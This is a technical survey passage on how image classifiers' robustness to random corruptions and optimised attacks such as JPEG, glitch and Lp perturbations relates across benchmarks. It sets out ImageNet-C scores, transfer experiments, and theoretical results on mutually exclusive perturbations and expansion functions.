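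Even AutoAttack can miss errors. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 model whose lowest known robust accuracy comes from a transfer attack, which uses adversarial images made for another network. Gradient-based searches on the model itself had overestimated its robustness. These benchmarks have no equivalent of AutoAttack for glitch, snow or warping, so a simple precaution is to increase the number of search steps and the distortion size, and to distrust any model whose accuracy barely falls.

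## Random corruptions compared with optimised attacks

A weak search for damaging distortions makes a network look more robust than it is. The extreme case is an unoptimised attack, which chooses the distortion's settings at random. Random distortion also matters in its own right, because bad weather, unsteady cameras and poor compression spoil photographs unintentionally. Testing against it takes much less computation than testing against an optimised attack, but published comparisons give little evidence that a network's score on random fog or random JPEG damage predicts its score against the matching attack.

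### ImageNet-C and its error score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of random distortion. The test applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression). Several of the optimised attacks, including JPEG, snow, pixel and fog, were developed from these corruptions.

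The JPEG corruption in ImageNet-C is ordinary JPEG compression at low quality, so nobody chooses the coefficients to cause an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved every ImageNet-C image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so even the images with Gaussian noise have slight compression artifacts.

Corruption robustness is average accuracy over random distortions, while robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted distortion of each picture. Suppose, for every picture, 1 in 100 settings of a distortion fools a network. The network then scores 99% when the settings are random and 0% when an attacker can find a setting that fools it.

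Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network f on a corruption c by its Corruption Error:

CE(c) = 100 × [E₁(f) + … + E₅(f)] / [E₁(AlexNet) + … + E₅(AlexNet)]

E₁ to E₅ are the error rates at the five severities, and AlexNet is an older network used as the baseline. The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a CE of 77 for JPEG compression, so it makes 77% as many errors as AlexNet on JPEG-compressed images. Its CE ranges from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur, and its mCE is 76.7.

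Some of that advantage comes from ResNet-50's lower error on uncorrupted images, which is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score, which subtracts each network's error on uncorrupted images before dividing by AlexNet's result. ResNet-50 scores 105.0, so corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's.

### Six ResNet-50s, two rankings

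Kaufmann and colleagues tested six ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C and on their own eight core attacks, running each attack with both random settings and settings found by gradient search. Three of the models were trained with extra data augmentation. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of a photograph, DeepAugment passes photographs through randomly disturbed image-processing networks, and Mixup blends two photographs and their labels.

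| ResNet-50 variant | Mean accuracy, unoptimised attacks (%) | mCE (lower is better) | UA2, optimised attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.2 | 76.7 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 65.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 69.2 | 4.8 |
| L2-trained | 43.2 | 89.0 | 13.9 |
| L∞-trained | 40.6 | 85.1 | 10.0 |

The unoptimised attacks and mCE rank the networks almost identically, with the three augmented networks first, the ordinary one fourth and the two adversarially trained ones last. Across the six, the correlation between the two scores is −0.93, negative because a low mCE is good. Under optimised attacks, the two adversarially trained networks move from the bottom to the top, and the correlation between the unoptimised and optimised scores is −0.86. A developer who chose by either random test would pick DeepAugment, which is less than a quarter as accurate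 as L2 training once the attacker searches. (The caption of this table in the paper pairs mCE with the optimised attacks, but the main text and the numbers both pair it with the unoptimised ones.)

The reversal is only partial, because the ordinary ResNet-50 does worse than the three augmented networks on all three measures. Among the four networks without adversarial training, unoptimised and optimised scores are positively correlated (0.80). L2 training also does better than L∞ training on both kinds of score. So the negative correlation comes entirely from the gap between the adversarially trained networks and the rest.

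Much of that gap existed before any distortion. The L2-trained network labels only 56.1% of undistorted images correctly, against 76.1% for the ordinary network. Random distortion lowers the L2-trained network's accuracy by 12.9 points, or 23% of its correct answers, and the ordinary network's by 20.9 points, or 27%. By this measure, L2 training also helps a little against random distortion, but not enough to make up for its lower accuracy on undistorted images.

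Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against L∞ attacks that other researchers had already broken. They used a small-image version of their ImageNet-P benchmark, which shows a network a sequence of slightly changing frames and counts how often its answer flips, whether or not the answer is right. The defence cut the flip rate by 41% in relative terms. Training against an attack can evidently make a network's answers more stable under random changes even when it fails to stop the attack.

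### How much harm comes before the search

Each attack has a fixed part, which distorts the image whatever the attacker does, and a part that the attacker tunes. Glitch greys out the image and cuts it into bars before any search begins, while JPEG at random settings only adds faint random changes to the coefficients. The drop in accuracy from untouched images to images attacked at random settings therefore measures the harm done by the fixed part.

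Kaufmann and colleagues ran both versions against an ordinary ResNet-50 that correctly labelled 75.2% of 1,000 unaltered images. The fourth column below gives the share of the total accuracy loss that was present before the search. For glitch this is (75.2 − 55.8) / (75.2 − 10.0), or 30%. The last column gives the correlation between accuracy under that attack and accuracy under L∞ across the ten models in the 2023 benchmark's main results.

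| Attack | Accuracy, random settings (%) | Accuracy after search (%) | Share of loss before search (%) | Correlation with L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8 | 3.1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| JPEG | 74.3 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Pixel | 74.1 | 4.8 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Elastic | 62.8 | 22.2 | 23 | −0.24 |
| Glitch | 55.8 | 10.0 | 30 | 0.02 |
| Wood | 55.7 | 30.8 | 44 | 0.65 |
| Gabor | 47.7 | 30.4 | 61 | −0.20 |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3 | 4.3 | 97 | −0.24 |

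The searches in this experiment were less damaging than those in the benchmark's main results. The same architecture averages 13.2% accuracy here and 1.6% there. If the third column used the main results, the share would be 26% for glitch and 37% for Gabor, but it would stay below 2% for JPEG, snow and pixel and above 90% for kaleidoscope.

Kaleidoscope is barely an adversarial attack on the ResNet-50, because its randomly coloured polygons sharply reduce the network's accuracy without any tuning. People can still recognise nearly all the objects behind the polygons. At random settings, an ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-tiny classifies 60.7% of images correctly, while an adversarially trained Swin-small classifies only 10.2%. The attack mostly measures whether a network can recognise an object behind clutter, which adversarial training doesn't seem to teach.

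This may explain why JPEG robustness accompanies L∞ robustness and glitch robustness does not, though the explanation is an inference from the table and not a finding of the paper. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist changes that an attacker has searched for, so it can remove most of the harm when nearly all of it comes from the search, as with JPEG. When much of the harm comes from the fixed part, the network also needs to cope with greyed-out or cluttered pictures, where newer architectures and more pretraining seem to matter more.

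The table supports this only in part. JPEG and snow have the smallest fixed parts and by far the highest correlations with L∞. But pixel also has almost no fixed part and a correlation of only 0.19, while wood has a large fixed part and a correlation of 0.65. Glitch also fits the explanation poorly, because the search still lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 46 points there, and adversarial training should reduce that loss. The attacker's freedom must also matter, and a pixel attacker has much less of it than a JPEG attacker. The ten models are also a selected group, as the JPEG–glitch correlation showed, so a different selection could change any figure in the last column.

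A better test would compare how much accuracy the search removes from each model. The per-attack figures for random settings cover too few models for this, only four, one of them adversarially trained. Random glitch lowers the accuracy of the adversarially trained Swin-small by 13.1 points, the same as for an ordinary ViT-small and less than the ResNet-50's 19.4. So adversarial training has not made that network unusually sensitive to the fixed part of glitch.

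Trying many random settings is much less effective than a gradient search. Kaufmann and colleagues gave a random grid search 1,000 attempts at each picture, and average accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 7.2% under their own method. Since 74.1% is well above the ResNet-50's average under a single random draw, the comparison must use another model or milder settings, so only the gap between the two methods is informative. Harmful settings are evidently so rare that random sampling almost never finds them.

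### Augmented networks under attack in 2019

In the 2019 version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues used UAR to score networks against each attack, including networks trained on varied images but never on attacked ones.

| Network | JPEG | L∞ | Elastic | Fog | Snow | Mean of the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| With Stylized ImageNet | 1.8 | 2.9 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
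| With Patch Gaussian | 1.8 | 4.5 | 28.2 | 23.9 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| With AugMix | 1.8 | 6.1 | 38.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 23.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 26.5 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, about a billion images | 1.9 | 3.0 | 29.4 | 26.2 | 20.3 | 19.0 |

AugMix raised the score on snow from 11.9 to 24.7 and also improved the scores on fog, elastic and L∞, but JPEG stayed at 1.8. Training on a billion images brought large gains on fog and snow but almost none on JPEG or L∞. Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise to small patches of the training images, didn't help with JPEG either, even though a JPEG attack looks much like noise. Training on random noise therefore prepares a model poorly for noise that an attacker has chosen.

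The network becomes more robust to snow but remains weak, since its score of 24.7 is about a quarter of what direct training achieves. In Kang and colleagues' examples, the snowflakes became fainter during optimisation but misled the network more than heavy random flakes did. A network that has learned to handle heavy random snow may therefore still have trouble with optimised snow.

### Does training on one corruption help with another?

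Robustness also transfers unevenly between random corruptions. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, using 16 broad classes such as dog and car, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. Each network was more accurate than human observers on the distortion it was trained on, but this robustness rarely transferred to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people. Training on uniform noise and testing on salt-and-pepper noise gave equally poor results.

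Adding more distortions to the training set didn't fix this. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each did well on the eight distortions it was trained on, but got only 11 to 14% right on the noise left out. Networks trained directly on that noise get over 70% right.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, found much more transfer among the corruptions of ImageNet-C. They trained one network on each corruption, mixing corrupted and clean pictures half and half, and compared it with a network that saw only clean ones. Write R(m, c) for the accuracy of network m under corruption c divided by its accuracy on clean pictures. With m₁ trained on c₁, m₂ on c₂ and s on clean pictures, the overlap score is the larger of zero and

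½ × { [R(m₁, c₂) − R(s, c₂)] / [R(m₂, c₂) − R(s, c₂)] + [R(m₂, c₁) − R(s, c₁)] / [R(m₁, c₁) − R(s, c₁)] }

Each fraction is the share of the possible gain achieved by training on the other corruption, much like the share used earlier for JPEG and glitch training. The score is 1 when the corruptions are identical and 0 when neither helps with the other. Because the score is an average, it can hide one-way transfer. The CIFAR-10 shares for JPEG and glitch are 78% in one direction and 4% in the other, which would give a score of about 0.4 and wrongly suggest that each kind of training helps moderately against the other attack.

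The three noises overlapped strongly, as did the broader group of corruptions that damage texture, namely noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. The pattern was very similar for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The finding on noise seems to contradict Geirhos and colleagues, since one of the ImageNet-C noises is a colour version of salt-and-pepper. However, they trained their single-distortion networks differently, without clean pictures and with noise that could replace up to 95% of the pixels. Transfer may fail under stronger noise, just as L2 training protected against weak warping but not strong warping.

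Overlap also skews mCE, because a method that helps with one blur also gains on the other three. Laugros and colleagues split ImageNet-C into the eight corruptions that overlap most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean CE by 15 points on the first group and 8 on the second, and ANT, a method that trains on noise, lowered it by 21 and 5. They also found two corruptions that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C, one that paints a border around the picture and one that covers a random square. On both, three of the four networks known for their ImageNet-C scores did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50, and the exception was AugMix.

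### The frequency account

The best-known explanation for these groups concerns frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad, smooth variation and high frequencies for fine detail. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Noise is spread evenly across all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, while fog and loss of contrast mostly alter low ones.

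Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this to explain an odd side effect. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both help with noise and blur, but harm accuracy under fog and low contrast. On the severest contrast corruption of CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. They suspected that both kinds of training push a network to rely on low frequencies, and tested this in three ways:

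- They added one wave pattern at a time to the pictures, always at the same L2 size. The ordinary network made many errors for all but the lowest frequencies. The other two withstood high frequencies far better but were somewhat worse at the very lowest.
- They added random noise confined to a band of frequencies. In the narrowest low-frequency band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two, and in high-frequency bands it did much worse.
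- They put a filter in front of the network that removes high frequencies. Accuracy rose under noise and blur and fell under fog and low contrast, just as it does after noise training.

The filter experiment is the strongest evidence, since it changes only the frequencies that reach the network and reproduces the trade-off.

Frequency content doesn't always predict transfer. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse at fog itself, with accuracy falling from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the worst. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to the noise destroying the natural statistics of the photographs, and treats low-frequency robustness as harder to gain. Mixing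 many kinds of augmentation works better than targeting one frequency band. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) describes AugMix as particularly effective, and its error maps show AugMix helping at some high and middle frequencies.

The account fits some results for optimised attacks. It would explain why L2 training failed against fog in the 2019 grid but helped against JPEG, since most of the wave patterns a JPEG attacker can change are fine ones. The account is harder to apply to Glitch, because greying out alters colour over broad areas while the shifted bars add sharp edges.

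The frequency content of an optimised attack depends on the network it targets, whereas random fog is generated the same way for every network. Yin and colleagues found that the changes that fool an ordinary network are mostly high-frequency, and that adversarial training shifts them towards low frequencies. Frequency is therefore likely to be a better guide to transfer between random corruptions than between optimised attacks.

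### A 2025 comparison of fine-tuned models

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports a much closer link between random and optimised distortion than the six ResNet-50s showed. The study fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, each with two versions of L∞ adversarial training at 4/255. It then measured the accuracy of the 80 resulting models on unmodified images, under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, and under a pool of 11 common corruptions that includes JPEG compression. For every pair of these five accuracies, it calculated how closely the two rankings of the models matched. The average strength of the correlation was 0.795, ranging from 0.681 to 0.849 across the datasets. It was 0.850 for large models and 0.611 for small ones.

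The two results are compatible. The reversal among the ResNet-50s came from comparing adversarial training with augmentation, whereas all 80 models in the study had L∞ adversarial training. Within each of the two ResNet-50 groups, networks that did better under random settings also tended to do better after the search. The 0.795 figure averages absolute correlations, so a strong negative correlation would raise it as much as a strong positive one, and four of its ten pairs involve accuracy on unmodified images. Because the study pools the corruptions, it also does not show whether L∞ robustness correlates with robustness to JPEG compression in particular.

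## Mathematical reasons why robustness carries over or fails to

The simplest mathematical reason for robustness to carry over is that one attack's allowed distortions include all of the other's. If attacker B can make every image that attacker A can, a model's true accuracy under A can never be lower than under B, because any image A uses to fool the model is also available to B. Robustness gained by training against B therefore carries over to A.

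### One block of a JPEG image

Take a single block of 8 by 8 values from one channel, and suppose the attacker may change each of its 64 cosine coefficients by at most ε. The transform is orthonormal, meaning that its 64 wave patterns are at right angles to one another and each has length 1. Such a transform only rotates or reflects a list of numbers, so it leaves the list's length unchanged. Write c for the change in the coefficients and d for the resulting change in the pixel values. Then

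‖d‖₂ = ‖c‖₂ = √(c₁² + … + c₆₄²) ≤ √(64ε²) = 8ε

No single entry in a list can exceed the length of the whole list, so no pixel value changes by more than 8ε either. (Adding up the sizes of all 64 patterns at one pixel gives the exact maximum, which is about 6.98ε at every position.)

If the pixel change has an L2 size of at most ε, the coefficient change does too, so no coefficient can move by more than ε. The set of JPEG changes therefore contains every L2 change of size at most ε and lies inside the set of L2 changes of size at most 8ε.

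This gives a reason to expect L2 training to help against JPEG attacks, and to help more than L∞ training. If a block had two values instead of 64, the JPEG limit would be a square and the L∞ pixel limit would be another square, tilted relative to the first. A circle through the corners of one also covers the other, because rotating a circle doesn't change it. Covering the JPEG square with a pixel square takes a bigger square, whose corners extend far beyond the JPEG square. For the real block, the L∞ limit would have to be 6.98ε, which also permits changes with an L2 size of about 56ε, so the network would have to learn to withstand far more than the JPEG attacker can do. In the 2019 grid, L2 training did give more JPEG robustness than L∞ training at every paired size.

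On a full-size picture, the guarantee is much weaker. One channel of 224 by 224 values has 50,176 coefficients, so the factor of 8 becomes √50,176, or 224. An L2 limit has to reach 224ε to cover every JPEG change of size ε, while the JPEG set is certain to contain only L2 changes up to ε. Most L2 limits used in training fall between ε and 224ε, so they cover only some of the JPEG attacker's options.

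Robustness seems able to transfer even when the training limit doesn't contain every change the attacker can make. In the 2025 CIFAR-10 experiment, the L2-trained network scored 70.0% under L2 and 64.2% under JPEG. If the L2 limit had contained all the JPEG changes, the JPEG score could not have been lower than the L2 score, at least with perfect searches. So the JPEG attacker could make changes outside the L2 limit, but L2 training still gave most of the protection that direct JPEG training did.

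### What the simple case leaves out

The actual attack of Kang and colleagues differs from the one in this derivation. Its colour conversion is linear but not a rotation, so it stretches some changes more than others. It also halves the resolution of the colour channels, which discards fine colour detail whatever the attacker does.

A JPEG encoder also divides each coefficient by a number from a table, usually a larger one for finer patterns. If the limit ε applies after the division and the table entry is 16, the attacker can change the original coefficient by up to 16ε. If every entry were 16, the bound for a block would rise from 8ε to 128ε. With unequal entries, the cube of allowed changes becomes a box, and the attacker can usually change the finest patterns the most.

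The published accuracies suggest that this scaling matters. Without it, adding up the three channels and their conversion factors limits the total L2 change to about 1,150ε, apart from the detail lost to rounding and halving, so a JPEG attack of size 2 would stay below about 2,300. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, direct training reaches 19.9% accuracy against L2 attacks of size 4,800 but only 1.1% against JPEG attacks of size 2. These figures come from different networks, so they don't strictly contradict the unscaled bound, but it would be odd for the much smaller attack to be so much harder to resist. More likely, the real JPEG attack permits far larger pixel changes than the unscaled bound allows.

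Finally, the JPEG attack rounds the coefficients, which can move each one by up to half a unit more. The smallest attack size Kang and colleagues used in training was 0.03125. At that size, rounding can move a coefficient 16 times as far as the attacker is allowed to, so part of the attack's effect is ordinary JPEG compression.

### Why overlap explains little about elastic and glitch

The elastic attack limits how far colours move across the picture, but a small movement can change pixel values a lot. If a picture is black on its left half and white on its right, sliding it sideways by a quarter of a pixel, the smallest elastic size in the 2019 grid, makes the column at the boundary take a quarter of its colour from its neighbour. Each value in that column changes by about 64 out of 255, while the largest L∞ size in the grid was 32. Sliding the picture by one whole pixel produces a change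 with an L2 size of about 6,600, larger than any L2 attack in the grid.

An elastic attack moves pixels, so it can make big changes at edges but none in flat areas such as uniform sky, while an Lp attack can add faint patterns anywhere. At useful perturbation sizes, neither attack's set of possible images contains the other's.

Glitch behaves similarly where it shifts colour channels across an edge, and its greying changes the picture whatever settings the attacker chooses. A small ε for glitch in Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark therefore does not guarantee a small pixel change.

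Overlap is sufficient for transfer but not necessary. On CIFAR-10, training against JPEG attacks gave about three quarters as much protection against glitch attacks as training on glitch directly, and containment doesn't explain this. Training against glitch gave almost no protection against JPEG. A problem simple enough to solve exactly helps show when a conflict is unavoidable.

### A task in which two kinds of robustness exclude each other

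Tramèr and Boneh studied an artificial task with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example is a list of d + 1 numbers. The first number, the strong feature, equals the label with a fixed probability p₀ of at least one half, and minus the label otherwise. The other d numbers are weak features. Each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η = α/√d for a constant α.

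With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02, so one weak feature gives the right label only 50.8% of the time. The sum of all 10,000 weak features averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, and its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

An attacker can defeat either source of information, but the changes required are very different. Reversing the strong feature means changing one number by 2. Reversing the weak features means shifting each of them by 2η, or 0.04, after which they look exactly like the weak features of the other class.

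| Norm | Cost of reversing the strong feature | Cost of reversing all 10,000 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2 | 0.04 |
| L2 | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | 2 | 400 |

An L∞ attacker with a limit of 0.04 can reverse all the weak features but can barely change the strong one, so a classifier robust to this attacker must use the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature but can shift the sum of the weak ones by only 2 out of 200, so a classifier robust to this attacker must use the weak features.

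Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, so none does better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. They call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

The proof compares the images that the two attackers produce:

| True label | Attack | Strong feature now typical of | Weak features now typical of |
|---|---|---|---|
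| +1 | L∞ | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | L1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | L∞ | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | L1 | −1 | +1 |

The first two rows are statistically identical, although their true labels differ. So are the last two. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on images of the first kind and b the probability that it answers +1 on images of the second kind. Then

accuracy under L∞ = ½ (a + 1 − b)

accuracy under L1 = ½ (b + 1 − a)

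The two accuracies add up to 1 for any a and b, so any gain against one attack is an equal loss against the other. More data, a larger network or a better training method can't help, because the attacked images carry no information about which case they came from. These are only two of the attacks allowed within the limits, and accuracy against the strongest allowed attacks can't be higher.

The argument extends to other pairs of norms p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, as long as p is below 2. It does not cover L2, which pairs with itself. A small L2 perturbation cannot reverse either kind of feature, since reversing the weak ones takes a perturbation of L2 size 2α however many there are (see the table). This may be one reason why L2 training transfers relatively well to both L1 and L∞ attacks in practice, though the theorem doesn't prove that.

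### Noise against rotation

Tramèr and Boneh's second theorem replaces L1 noise with small rotations and translations, which move pixels much as an elastic attack does. They arranged the features in a grid and gave the strong feature a normal distribution centered on the label, with variance 1/α². All the weak features follow the same distribution, so moving them makes no difference. A rotation or translation matters only because it can move the strong feature to one of N positions. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7, or 49.

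A random move hides the strong feature among N similar numbers, so the example becomes statistically close to one in which every feature is weak. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. An example whose strong feature has the opposite sign ends up with nearly the same distribution after a random move. The attacker can therefore use one move to hide the strong feature and a second to make the example look as if that feature had the opposite sign all along. After both moves, the strong feature is still in one of the N positions. The comparison in the table then again holds approximately, and the average error over L∞ and spatial attacks is at least ½ minus a term of order 1/√N.

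That term has no stated constant, so the theorem alone is not very informative at N = 49. Tramèr and Boneh therefore estimated the limit by simulation for α = 2 and d of at least 200. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has less than 10% error against the L∞ attack, and one that ignores the 49 positions and sums the other features has less than 10% error against the spatial attack. But any classifier has an error of roughly 42.5% or more when averaged over the two attacks.

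### Mixing two attacks

Robustness to each of two attacks doesn't imply robustness to a blend of them. Tramèr and Boneh gave an example with an L∞ limit of 1.5η, which is smaller than in their first theorem, and an L1 limit of 3, which is larger. At these limits, a classifier can withstand both attacks on at least 65% of examples. The classifier adds 3 times the sign of the strong feature to a weighted sum of the weak ones. Taking the sign caps the harm the L1 attacker can do through the strong feature.

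An attacker can combine two thirds of the L∞ budget with one third of the L1 budget on the same example. The L∞ part shifts every weak feature by η, so that their mean is zero for both classes. The L1 part shifts the strong feature by 1, to exactly zero. None of the features then depends on the label, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

For a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of a weighted sum of the features, a blend of two Lp attacks is no stronger than the better of the two. A blend of L∞ noise with a rotation or translation can be stronger, even against a linear classifier. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on images behaved much like this. On CIFAR-10, blending L∞ and L1 attacks lowered union accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, while blending L∞ and spatial attacks lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, blending L∞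 and spatial attacks lowered it from 83.8% to 62.6%. A developer who tests JPEG and glitch separately could likewise miss a weakness to a blend of milder versions of the two.

### The same conflict on real images

Tramèr and Boneh tested for the conflict in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained some networks against one attack and others against all attacks at once, then measured each network's accuracy on 1,000 test images, running several searches per attack. The table gives the MNIST accuracies in per cent.

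| Trained against | Untouched images | L∞ | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| The worst of the three for each image | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

The L∞-trained and L1-trained networks fail almost completely on each other's attacks, as in the artificial task, but L1 and L2 training each give considerable robustness to the other's attack. Training one network on all three attacks gives a union accuracy of 52.4%, while separate networks trained on one attack each reach at least 71.8% on their own attack.

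On MNIST, the cause is partly that the L∞-trained network learned first-layer filters that don't respond to pixel values below 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most pixels in these images are black, so an attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.3 can't activate the filters there. L1 and L2 attackers can push a few pixels past the threshold, but a gradient search can't identify which pixels to choose because the gradient below the threshold is zero.

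This makes the network look robust when it isn't. Under an L2 attack by projected gradient descent, the L∞-trained network scored 78.1%, better than the 74.7% of the network trained on L2 attacks. Under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's answers and not its gradients, the L∞-trained network scored 14.0%. Anyone using only gradient searches would have concluded that L∞ robustness transfers perfectly to L2. Training against all three attacks produced the same effect, so more training against gradient searches would not necessarily have exposed the problem.

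The conflict is much milder on CIFAR-10. A network trained on L1 attacks scored 66.2% under L1 and 53.4% under L∞, compared with 71.0% under L∞ for a network trained on L∞ directly. The L∞-trained network scored only 16.4% under L1, so transfer in that direction was weak. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image gave 65.7% under L∞, 62.5% under L1, and 61.1% when the network had to classify an image correctly under both attacks. That combined score could have reached 66.2% if nothing were lost by training on both.

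The small gap between 62.5% and 61.1% means that nearly every image the network classified correctly under L1 was also classified correctly under L∞. The two attacks therefore mostly succeed on the same images, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly under any attack.

The contrast between separate and joint training was sharper for spatial attacks. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network had about 9% accuracy under rotations and translations, little better than an ordinary network's 5.9%, and the network trained on spatial attacks had 0.0% under L∞ attacks. Training on both gave a union accuracy of 65.7%, against a ceiling of 71.0%. That network's average error was 27.6%, well below the 42.5% that the artificial task would impose.

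### What an artificial task can establish

The theorems prove that a conflict between two kinds of robustness can come from the data. In the artificial task, poor training cannot explain the conflict, because the limit holds for all classifiers.

These results don't establish that photographs resemble the task. Tramèr and Boneh state that their distributions are much simpler than real data and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize more narrowly that current networks rely on superficial statistics of images, and that these statistics share some properties with the weak features.

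Photographs may differ from the artificial task, where an attacked example no longer contains information about its label. In Kaufmann and colleagues' labelling study, people still labelled over 90% of JPEG and elastic images correctly. The distortions were chosen to fool a network rather than people, so the study doesn't test human robustness, but it does show that information about the label survived. A classifier that uses this information could in principle withstand both attacks. This is less clear for Glitch, because people had more trouble labelling those images.

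The CIFAR-10 results fit a middle position, in which joint training loses about five points for L∞ and L1 but keeps most of the robustness. The theorems cover Lp noise and small rotations and translations, so they don't quantify how robustness to JPEG attacks relates to robustness to glitch attacks.

### Variation and the expansion function

Another line of theory asks how much worse a particular model could do under an attack it has not seen. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call the known attack the source S and the unseen one the target T. They split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier that turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of h over an attack N is

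V(h, N) = the average over images x of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, with x₁ and x₂ ranging over the images that N allows for x

It measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same picture. Their bound on the loss gap is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ σ V(h, T)

where L_T and L_S are the average losses under the two attacks, ρ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the answer changes, and σ is the fastest rate at which the final classifier's output can change as the features change. One can see why by taking the worst image under T and the worst image under S. If T contains S, both images lie in T, so their features can't differ by more than the maximum in the definition. The loss can't differ by more than ρσ times that.

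The 2022 paper's definition of an unseen attack assumes that the target attack T contains the source attack S. This holds for an L2 attacker whose budget is larger than expected, but not for JPEG and glitch, since neither includes the other. One way around this is to let T be the union of JPEG and glitch. The paper tests its defences in the same way, using the union of the source and another attack as the target. A bound on the loss under the union also bounds the loss under glitch alone.

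A developer can't measure variation over an attack nobody has seen, so the paper introduces an expansion function s, which converts variation over the source into a limit on variation over the target:

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h in the class considered

An expansion function bounds a model's variation over an unseen attack in terms of its variation over a known one. The function must increase with its input, never fall below that input, and shrink to zero as the input does. Where such a function exists, reducing variation over the known attack also reduces the bound for the unseen one.

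For L2 attacks and a linear feature extractor h, the expansion function s is easy to find. If m is the largest factor by which h stretches any change, the variation of h over an L2 attack of size ε is 2mε. Moving from a source of size 1 to a target of size 3 triples the variation, so s(v) = 3v. More generally, Dai and colleagues proved in 2022 that a linear expansion function exists from a source attack with one Lp limit to the union of that attack with one under another Lp limit, for linear extractors whose largest and smallest stretching factors don't differ too much.

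Sometimes no function of a network's variation under the source attack can bound its variation under the target attack. If the source attack allows no change to the image, every network has zero variation under it, including networks whose outputs change greatly under the target attack. Training only on ordinary images is an example, and it gives no control over variation under any attack.

The same reasoning suggests why glitch training might not protect against JPEG, although the paper doesn't consider that pair. Suppose a simplified glitch attack only slides the red values along each row, wrapping them around at the ends. A feature that sums the red values in a row then has zero variation under this attack. A JPEG attacker can easily change the sum, so no expansion function from the simplified glitch attack to JPEG can cover this feature. In the other direction, the JPEG set contains every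 sufficiently small pixel change, so a linear feature that hardly changes under JPEG can't be very sensitive to any bounded pixel change. Real networks are not linear, but the 2025 results had the same one-way pattern.

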